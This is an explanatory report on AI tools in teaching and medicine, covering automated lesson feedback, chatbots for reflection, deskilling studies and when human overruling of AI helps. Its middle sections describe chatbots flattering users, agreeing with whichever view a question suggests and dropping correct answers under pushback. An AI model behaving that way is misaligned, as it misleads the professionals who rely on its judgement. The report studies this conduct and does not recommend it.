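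In Utah, the feedback covered "focusing questions", which ask pupils to explain their thinking, such as "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" rather than "What is the slope of this line?" Both groups already received standard reports from TeachFX, a company whose phone app records and analyses lessons. The treatment group also got a weekly email and a page about their focusing questions, and asked 4.6 more of them an hour than the other group, which asked 22.6. That is a good result for an email that only 53% to 65% of teachers opened in any given week. Two experienced maths coaches chose the best questions to quote in each email, so the feedback was not fully automatic.

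The same software produced the feedback and measured the result, so teachers may partly have learned to ask questions that the software recognises. If the questions were really better, pupils should have reasoned aloud more. Pupils reasoned aloud 0.66 more times an hour, on a base of 2.9, but the trial was too small to show whether this was a real increase, as the confidence interval runs from a small fall to a rise of more than half.

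The SAT trial gives better evidence on this point, because the software's count of learners' reasoning rose by 15% even though tutors never saw that count. The absolute rise is small, at 0.24 more instances an hour, or about one more in every three or four 75-minute sessions. Tutors still did more than 90% of the talking. Several followed a suggestion to ask "What questions do you have?" instead of "Any questions?", but learners stayed silent. Ten of the 17 tutors interviewed said getting learners to engage was the hardest part of the job.

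The researchers also sent some learners a report on how much their group had talked, but this made no further difference. One learner, whom they call Noah, said that even when he talked more, the report still showed the group talking less. Feedback has shifted the balance in one-to-one sessions, though. Mentors who received it in an earlier trial talked 5% less, and a meter on the screen during tutoring raised students' share of the talk by 13% to 14%. When the tutor stops talking, a lone student has to fill the silence because, unlike in a group, nobody else can.

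There is little sign so far that students learn more. In the programming course, students whose instructors checked the feedback completed slightly more of the second assignment (about 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance) and no more of the third. Practice test scores in the SAT trial did not change in four weeks. The feedback fairly reliably changes how teachers ask questions, but finding out whether students learn more would require a longer trial with a proper test at the end.

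### What a human mentor adds

In *A pair of ears in every lesson?*, Miles Berry, a professor of computing education at the University of Roehampton, describes a study by Nygren and colleagues (2025) that compared feedback from an AI with feedback from expert mentors in teaching simulations. The AI was more consistent and covered more topics, while the mentors responded better to particular teaching moments and to the emotional side of the work. Coaches interviewed for *ClassMind* (2025), a study of AI feedback on lessons, thought AI was good at counting who takes part and spotting patterns, but said that most coaching happens outside formal sessions, through conversations that build trust. Teachers in the same study pointed out that human coaches sometimes see "just five minutes" of a lesson, whereas an AI could observe all of it.

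Berry also reports that Sert and colleagues (2025) found that tools that automatically detect a teacher's questions prompted trainees to reflect on how they talked with pupils when combined with structured discussion and mentoring. The Utah interviews suggest some reasons why conversation matters. Only three of the seven treatment-group teachers interviewed clearly remembered the emails about focusing questions. One who had seen the figures on the app never worked out what a focusing question was. Nine of the 13 interviewees said they lacked time, and 12 said having a coach or a group of colleagues at the start helped them trust and use the feedback. A meeting with a mentor gives a teacher a fixed time to look at the data and someone to ask what it means.

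A mentor can also investigate a number that the software reports but doesn't explain. Hill and colleagues had nine coaches use M-Powering Teachers in 41 conversations with teachers. One coach noticed that a teacher's focusing questions were not always followed by any reasoning from pupils, so they both went back to the transcript to find out why. Some coaches used the software's mistakes, since arguing about why it had mislabelled a remark made the teacher think about what the label meant. Over half the coaches said the tool saved them time. The pilot didn't measure whether the teachers taught differently afterwards.

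General chatbots may also judge lessons by poor standards. Hill gave ChatGPT 5.1 the transcripts of three maths lessons that two experts had already rated. It agreed closely with the experts about the weak lesson, where a task meant to produce pie charts had turned into working out how many pizzas to order for 17 students. It differed most from them on the best lesson, in which pupils had to choose suitable graphs for several sets of data. It marked the teacher down for accepting more than one correct answer, although some of the tasks had more than one, and complained that the lesson "drifted" during paired discussions that the experts considered rich. It recommended short step-by-step directions, which would have left the pupils with less to think about.

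Three transcripts are too few to show how often this happens. Better instructions helped a little. When Hill had the model use her team's observation scheme, its advice came closer to the experts', but the model then rated the lesson too low. An experienced teacher might dismiss the advice, but a trainee who had just taught the best lesson of her life might follow it.

### Chatbots that prompt reflection

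Some developers use chatbots to draw out teachers' own accounts of their practice. Verșebeniuc, the technical developer of Maastricht University's EDbot, writes in *Designing EDbot, a reflective companion for education at UM* that it asks educators questions about their everyday teaching decisions and doesn't give answers. Berry has built a tool for trainee teachers that works from what they said in class. A trainee uploads a recording, the software transcribes it and deletes the audio, and she can edit the transcript before a Claude model comments on it. The comments refer to England's official framework for new teachers and end with one next step to discuss with her mentor.

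Berry reports that trainees find the comments more detailed than their mentors' feedback. When he gave the AI transcripts of lessons he had observed, it rarely contradicted the human view and often added points. This is encouraging, but he built the tool, and nobody has checked whether the extra points were correct. Berry calls the work a proof of concept and wants robust evidence before anyone recommends the tool widely. He also worries that trainees may read a detailed commentary and skip the thinking it should prompt. *Enhancing reflective practice in language teacher education* cites a similar concern that some trainees reflected only superficially when using video tools.

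Other studies of chatbots and reflection are small and rely heavily on what participants say about the experience, but people can enjoy a conversation, or feel they have gained insight from it, without changing how they teach. Lynam's (2024) master's thesis, *An exploration of the transformative use of Artificial Intelligence*, examined trainees' experiences and perspectives. In a study of 15 first-year trainees, Park, Chapman and Nelson compared ChatGPT-4's feedback on assignments with an expert's.

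Grading adds another difficulty. Nguyen, in *Enhancing Reflective Practice with AI-Facilitated Dialogue*, describes the redesign of a chatbot for trainees on school placements, which had to support reflection and make it assessable. A trainee who knows a lecturer will mark her reflection has a reason to write what lecturers like, such as a setback, a lesson learned and a resolution for next time. A chatbot can help her write this without her practice changing, so a better mark is weak evidence that she has reflected.

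A stronger study would give one group of trainees a chatbot, a second group the same questions on paper and a third group nothing. Some weeks later, observers who did not know which group each trainee was in would watch them teach. If the paper questions worked as well as the chatbot, the benefit would come from stopping to think, and paper would be a cheaper way to provide it.

### Why models agree with their users

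Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, matters more for reflection than for most tasks because the user wants to examine her own opinion. Hill and colleagues list sycophancy among the drawbacks of using ChatGPT as a coach.

Part of the cause is how companies train chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict text. People then compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly with the reward model.

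Suppose raters compare two equally good replies, one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeing one 55 times out of 100. The reward model learns to give agreement a small bonus. Because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, even that small bonus is enough to favour the agreeing reply when the two are otherwise equal. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency to agree in the chatbot.

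In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which reply people would choose in the comparison data they analysed. Raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with a mistaken user to a correct one. The five assistants the researchers tested praised an argument more warmly when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure.

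Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2022 that large models tended to repeat a user's political opinions back even before preference training, presumably because people who write to each other online often agree.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the usual tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

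### What agreement does to confidence

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, writing in *Science* in 2026, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with about 2,400 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

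Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in 2025 in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and thought it was less biased. In a further analysis, the researchers traced the extra certainty mainly to one-sided facts and the enjoyment mainly to validation. A company that removed only the validation could therefore leave most of the increase in certainty.

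Another 2026 experiment, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths at Princeton, shows how this can happen without any false statements. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with an AI's help. Someone might believe the rule is "even numbers going up in twos" when it is really "any even numbers". The set 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't show which is right, but each such example feels like confirmation. An ordinary chatbot held back discovery and raised confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn at random from the true rule discovered it five times as often.

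None of these experiments involved professionals making decisions about their own cases, and a teacher may take more care over a referral than a volunteer does over a number puzzle. But the teacher would still have no obvious way to notice that a chatbot had selected true facts to suit her view.

### Asking about the referral without giving away the answer

The teacher of the nine-year-old with the falling reading score is inclined to wait until Easter. She types, "He had two weeks off with flu before the January test, so it makes sense to wait, doesn't it?" The model replies that waiting is reasonable because illness can lower a score, a nine-point fall may be partly chance and the boy retells stories well. These points are all true, but she already knew most of them. The model doesn't mention his halting reading or that the free place may go to another child, because she didn't ask for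 reasons to refer him.

The model's agreement should barely raise her confidence. Suppose she is 60% sure that waiting is right. If a colleague who judges 80% of such cases correctly reviews the file independently and agrees, she can be 86% sure (0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2)). But if the model agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 66%. If she treats the model like the colleague, she will go to the parents' meeting 20 points more confident than she should be.

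She can detect this by asking the opposite question in a new conversation: "His score has dropped nine points and he reads haltingly, so he should be referred now, shouldn't he?" If the model agrees again, it is agreeing with whichever view the question suggests. The test takes about a minute, and a school could run it on a dozen old cases before recommending a chatbot to staff.

A better first message gives the facts, including those that count against her, before any opinion, and names both options: "Here are his scores and my notes. The choice is to refer him on Friday or wait until Easter. What would you need to know to choose between them, and which of my notes count for each?" She shouldn't add that she is leaning towards waiting, because the model's answers in Everett and colleagues' trial drifted towards the doctors' answers once it was given them.

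A model asked for a plan's weaknesses will find some even when the plan is sound, and a hesitant teacher might drop a good idea because the list was long. It helps to ask for the objections to both options, and then for the one fact that would change the decision, such as how he reads when nobody else is listening.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give its honest assessment even when people may not want to hear it, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Claude may be tactful as long as it stays honest. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society.

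The constitution's test for dependence is whether the person would approve of relying on the model if she thought about it. A teacher who wants a seating plan by nine o'clock probably doesn't want to be taught how to make one. But if a trainee has told the model that she wants to get better at planning, Claude should help her do it herself. The test seems sensible, but the model can apply it only if it has enough information to tell these cases apart.

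OpenAI's Model Spec has had a section against sycophancy since February 2025. Under it, the facts in a reply should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. When asked to critique the user's work, it should act as a firm sounding board and not hand out praise. The flu question above is almost exactly the case OpenAI had in mind. In 2025 the company also added guidance about emotional reliance, which tells models to support users' ties with other people.

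These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. In the summer of 2025, the two companies tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that all of them except OpenAI's o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of messages designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for the previous model. The companies have since replaced these models, so the figures do not show what a school would find today. Such tests may also miss replies like the one the teacher received about the flu, which contained no flattery or errors.

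Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Warmth is different from sycophancy, and a good mentor can be kind while still saying that a lesson was bad. But a company that tracks which model people return to will find it hard to tell how much of the appeal comes from warmth and how much from sycophancy.

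### How much should a model challenge a professional?

A model that challenged everything would be a poor partner. The teacher has heard the boy read and met his parents, while the model has only what she typed. If it keeps pressing for a referral after she has mentioned that a specialist assessed him last month, it wastes her time and could wear down a sound judgement. ChatGPT's complaints about Hill's best lesson show that a model's objections can be wrong. Rathje's participants also enjoyed the disagreeing chatbot less, and teachers who find a tool tiresome will stop using it or switch to one that agrees with them.

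But enjoyment is a bad guide to what helps a professional, and not everyone wants agreement. The 15 Australian trainees valued critical feedback over positive feedback, according to the subtitle of the article about them, *Beyond artificial encouragement*. Trainees expect criticism, and they may take it more easily than someone who has come to a chatbot for reassurance after a bad day. The model can't always identify which kind of user it has, so it makes sense for a user who wants her reasoning tested to say so at the start.

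The model should probably change its view when the user offers a new fact and keep it when the user only insists. If the teacher replies, "I've taught for twenty years and I'm sure," that is slight evidence of how reliable she is but not evidence about the boy. If she replies that he had flu, the model should reconsider. A school can test for this as easily as for leading questions, by pushing back once with a fact and once without.

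One weakness of the rule is that the model has to rely on the facts she gives it. A teacher who wants to wait can mention the flu and leave out the guessing at long words. Unlike a chatbot, a colleague who has also taught the boy could point out the omission.

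## What happens to professional skill when AI help becomes routine

Most ways of catching an AI's errors depend on a professional who knows the work well enough to notice them. Professionals learn the work by doing it, and AI now does part of it for them. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, could therefore weaken human oversight even in a school or hospital that designed its oversight well.

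### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described factories that had handed routine control to computers and kept a person to take over when something went wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

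Watching a machine does not keep its operator in practice. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator must also judge whether the machine's decisions are acceptable, although the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

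Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice. Marking software has the same problem. If it gets one essay in a hundred badly wrong and a teacher checks 30 a week, she will see a serious error about once every three weeks.

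### Losing a skill, never having it and not using it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* contrasts deskilling with "never-skilling", in which a person fails to develop an ability because AI does the work they would have learned it from. It takes both terms from Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning something wrong from the AI's errors.

A person may also have a skill and not use it. A teacher who has marked essays for twenty years and now approves an AI's marks might still mark as well as ever if she read the essays. A school could find out by removing the software and giving her a good reason to try. If her marks are sound at once, she had only stopped using the skill. If they are poor at first and improve over a few weeks, the skill had faded. If they stay poor until someone teaches her, she probably never had it. A single test after a period of AI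 use can't tell these cases apart, and most studies include only one such test.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations that find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after (a fall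 of 6.0 points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods that differed in more than the software. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the article leaves unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

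Rates fell the most at the clinics where they had been highest. The researchers say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to come down on their own. That would explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the overall rate was unusually high in the first period.

When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The same tool had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. If the patients were similar and the doctors had only become careless on days without AI, detection on AI days should have risen above the old rate. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out other trends, but it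 also counts against a real loss of skill. They suggest that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated without the AI, which would mean they still had the skill but weren't fully using it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted growths of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

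| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill after the AI was withdrawn. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. But the interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

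Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI when the researchers measured them, and the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI permanently. If so, hospitals should worry most about days when the system is down, because their doctors will be working without help they have come to expect.

### Pupils, students and programmers

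Experiments on learning can show more, because researchers can randomly choose who gets AI. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with one that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI.

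According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test without it, equivalent to a class average falling from 60 marks to about 50. Pupils with the hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test. Teachers would have seen far better practice work from both groups, although neither had learned more. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

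The chatbot's hints prevented the harm, but it is hard to say which feature was responsible. Teachers had designed the hints for the lessons, so a school that only tells an ordinary chatbot not to give answers may get a different result.

Adults can fail to learn in the same way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The gap in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they may have chosen to delegate because they were less interested in learning the library.

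One new experiment had a different result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI while learning scored 7.2 percentage points higher on this test, and 3.9 points higher a week later (p = 0.068, so the later gain could be chance). Students who broke the rules during the first test probably account for some of the immediate gain, about a fifth by the researchers' estimate.

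These students mostly asked the chatbot to explain things. They had the same limited time as the others, but with AI they spent less of it writing and more of it reading. Students who had the AI do the work for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later, when they wrote without AI, they did no better. This group was only about half a dozen people, 9% of the students who used AI. Better evidence comes from experiments that steer learners towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them learners did better on later tests when the design or instructions encouraged them to use the AI for help with their own work.

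### Why trainees are a separate case

Experienced professionals who rely on AI may lose skills, while trainees may never gain them. Experience also gives some protection against wrong advice, as it did for the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues. A teacher who has planned hundreds of lessons can see that the ten-minute discussion in an AI's plan will take her class twenty-five, because her own discussions have overrun. A trainee who uses AI plans will see lessons overrun too, but she won't have made the wrong estimate herself. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked, and that classroom instruction alone is not enough.

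Trainees also gain the most from good help. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI, while the experienced ones did not. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or distracting once they understand the subject. Keeping AI away from trainees is therefore too simple. But Contractor and Reyes describe research by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers' work. The senior lawyers probably knew enough to learn from the drafts.

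People have experience in particular tasks, not whole careers. A teacher with twenty years in secondary schools is a novice when she first teaches a six-year-old to read. Similarly, the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study were professionals learning something new. Applying these results to trainee teachers is still an inference, because the participants in these experiments were learning other things.

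### What workers say about their own effort

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had used generative AI for. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

The survey measured how much effort people said they had made. It did not test their skill or follow them over time, so it does not prove that AI weakens thinking, although many people have cited it as proof. Making less effort could be sensible, as it is when someone uses a calculator for division. People may also think less about easy tasks and trust AI more with them, in which case the trust would not have caused the lower effort.

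People can greatly misjudge how AI affects their work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In their own experiment, students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the real gain.

### Skills worth giving up and skills AI can build

Losing a skill is often worth it. Few teachers can now calculate averages by hand as fast as their predecessors could, and their pupils are no worse off. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an expert opinion paper on medicine, suggests that AI could take over repetitive work such as documentation, billing and scheduling. Surgeons would not need to keep practising billing in case the software failed.

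Professionals can give up a skill reasonably safely when the tool is reliable, its failures are obvious, and no other skill depends on the one they are losing. A program that adds up marks meets all three conditions. Handing essay marking to AI does not meet the last one, because teachers also learn from reading the essays what their pupils misunderstood and what to teach next. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* similarly warns that ultrasound trainees who learn to measure only with AI may lack the skill to recognise when it is wrong, although the review found no direct evidence that this has happened to people who do the scans.

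AI can also teach skills that last after the guidance is removed. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees used a robot to practise stitching kidney wounds, making every stitch themselves while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a comparison group in sessions without the guidance, and led on six key measures in the final session.

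### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A teacher could similarly mark one class's essays without AI every half-term. This seems sensible, but the Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from it. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than a short spell in each shift, yet detection fell in those examinations. Either the fall was not a loss of skill or unaided practice alone did not prevent it. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, so she gets practice without correction. A teacher would learn more from marking without AI if a colleague marked the same essays and they compared results.

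Some experimental evidence supports asking people to make their own attempt before they see the AI's. In *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues asked adults to write an argumentative essay in one of three ways. One group had to submit a position and outline before using the AI, then record at least one disagreement with it and rewrite the text themselves. Another group used the AI's text with minimal changes, and the third wrote alone. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote another essay without AI. On a seven-point scale for reasoning, the group that had used the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than the group that had written alone. The group that had written an outline first did not score lower than those who wrote alone.

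The effect was small and measured within an hour, and Liu and colleagues say it does not demonstrate lasting deskilling. The people who wrote alone had just practised the task, while those who adopted the AI's text had barely written anything. This difference in practice may explain the whole effect, but it would still be a reason to make people write first.

Exercises in checking AI have weaker support so far. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, but they apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped. Every student heard the lecture,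 so the study can't show whether it made anyone better at checking. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial were still misled after 20 hours of training in AI, but that trial had no untrained group either.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A school that wants teachers to practise finding errors can avoid this by planting them in old essays during a training session. It should tell the teachers afterwards which errors they missed and which correct marks they changed, because Hayden's students show that people may not work this out on their own. A fair trial would give half the teachers this exercise and the other half the same time to mark essays, then test both groups a term later with new errors.

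Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well their staff work without AI, and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that such audits make patients safer. A school could do something similar by having all its teachers mark the same twenty old essays without AI once a year, with a new set of essays each year. Some sets may be harder to mark than others, so an experienced marker from outside the school would need to mark each set too. The school would also have to run the first audit before it bought the software, to have a baseline for later results.

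## When a human final say improves the outcome and when it does not

If a school audits how well its teachers mark without AI, it won't learn whether they improve an AI's marks when they can change them. People are usually given the final say because they are expected to make such improvements. Psychologists began comparing experts with simple formulas in the 1940s, and the experts mostly did worse.

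### Formulas against experts

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a comparison of two ways of predicting how 162 new students at the University of Minnesota would do in their first term. One was a formula that used a student's high school class rank and aptitude test score. The other was the judgement of a college counsellor, who had the same two numbers, further test results, a form about the student's background and an interview. Despite this extra information, the counsellors' predictions were no better than the formula's. For men, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the marks students went on to get, and the counsellors' had a correlation of 0.35 (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). For women the two were almost level, at 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors.

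Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons of predictions by experts and by formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies and experts in eight, with little difference in the other 65.

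A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, and it weighs its inputs by how past cases turned out, which a counsellor rarely hears about. But Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. If it predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema this week, and we then learn that he has broken his leg, we should ignore the prediction. However, people too often think they have found such an exception. Sarbin's counsellors presumably thought that some of what they heard in the interviews was just as decisive.

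### The arithmetic of overruling a machine

Most of these studies compared an expert and a formula working separately. A professional with the final say sees the machine's answer and may change it, so her value depends on when she changes it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *A* the probability that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and *B* the probability that the final decision is right when the AI is wrong. Then:

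accuracy of the pair = aA + (1 − a)B

Suppose a tool advises teachers whether to refer a child for reading support or to wait. A teacher makes the right decision in 96% of cases where the tool is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong. The table shows what she would do with 1,000 recommendations from tools of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Wrong advice she corrects | Right advice she spoils | Accuracy of the pair |
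| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90 | 28 | 76.2% |
| 80% | 60 | 32 | 82.8% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 89.4% |
| 99% | 3 | 40 | 95.3% |

A teacher who corrects 30% of a tool's mistakes and spoils 4% of its right answers improves the outcome when the tool is right 80% of the time. She makes it slightly worse when the tool is right 90% of the time, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The break-even accuracy is B ÷ (B + 1 − A), where B is the share of mistakes she corrects and A is the share of right answers she keeps right. Here it is 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or about 88%.

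In practice *B* probably falls as tools improve, because the remaining mistakes will more often be in cases that people also find hard, and because people check a reliable tool less. But *A* can rise if the teacher learns to overrule the tool only when she has found a definite fact it lacked, such as the nine-year-old's two weeks of flu. She might then keep 99.9% of the right answers and correct only 15% of the wrong ones, half the earlier share. Her break-even point would be 0.15 ÷ 0.151, or about 99%, so her final say could still improve the results of a far better tool.

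### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They use "human augmentation" for cases where the pair does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where the pair does better than either alone. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision.

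Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews measured differences in units of standard deviations.

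| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The pair against the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Professionals who use AI usually do better than they would have done without it, but on average the pair does worse than the professional or the AI alone, whichever is better. The second result probably slightly understates how well the pair does, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. It also comes from few studies in the newer review, where only 171 of 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular school or hospital.

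The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a pattern that fits the arithmetic. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The review illustrates this with two tasks from the same experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

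The formula implies that the hotel group changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones to end up at 69%, even if it never corrected a mistake (0.69 ÷ 0.73 = 0.945). The bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90%, even if it kept every right answer (0.17 ÷ 0.27 = 0.63). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

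In a late 2023 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those with the usual reference sources 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it used a prompt the researchers had refined, whereas the doctors wrote their own, so part of the gap may be due to differences in prompting skill. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using a purpose-built version came much closer to the AI's own score. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the 2023 trial matters mainly because it made people ask whether doctors were getting in the way.

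Experiments may also underrate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review and finds that the typical one gave people 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the pair tended to beat the better of the two working alone (by 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the pair fell short by 0.31.

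None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the gap. But it makes sense that people can't learn when to overrule an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. Teachers often don't find out. If the boy joins the reading group and improves, nobody will know whether he would have improved without it.

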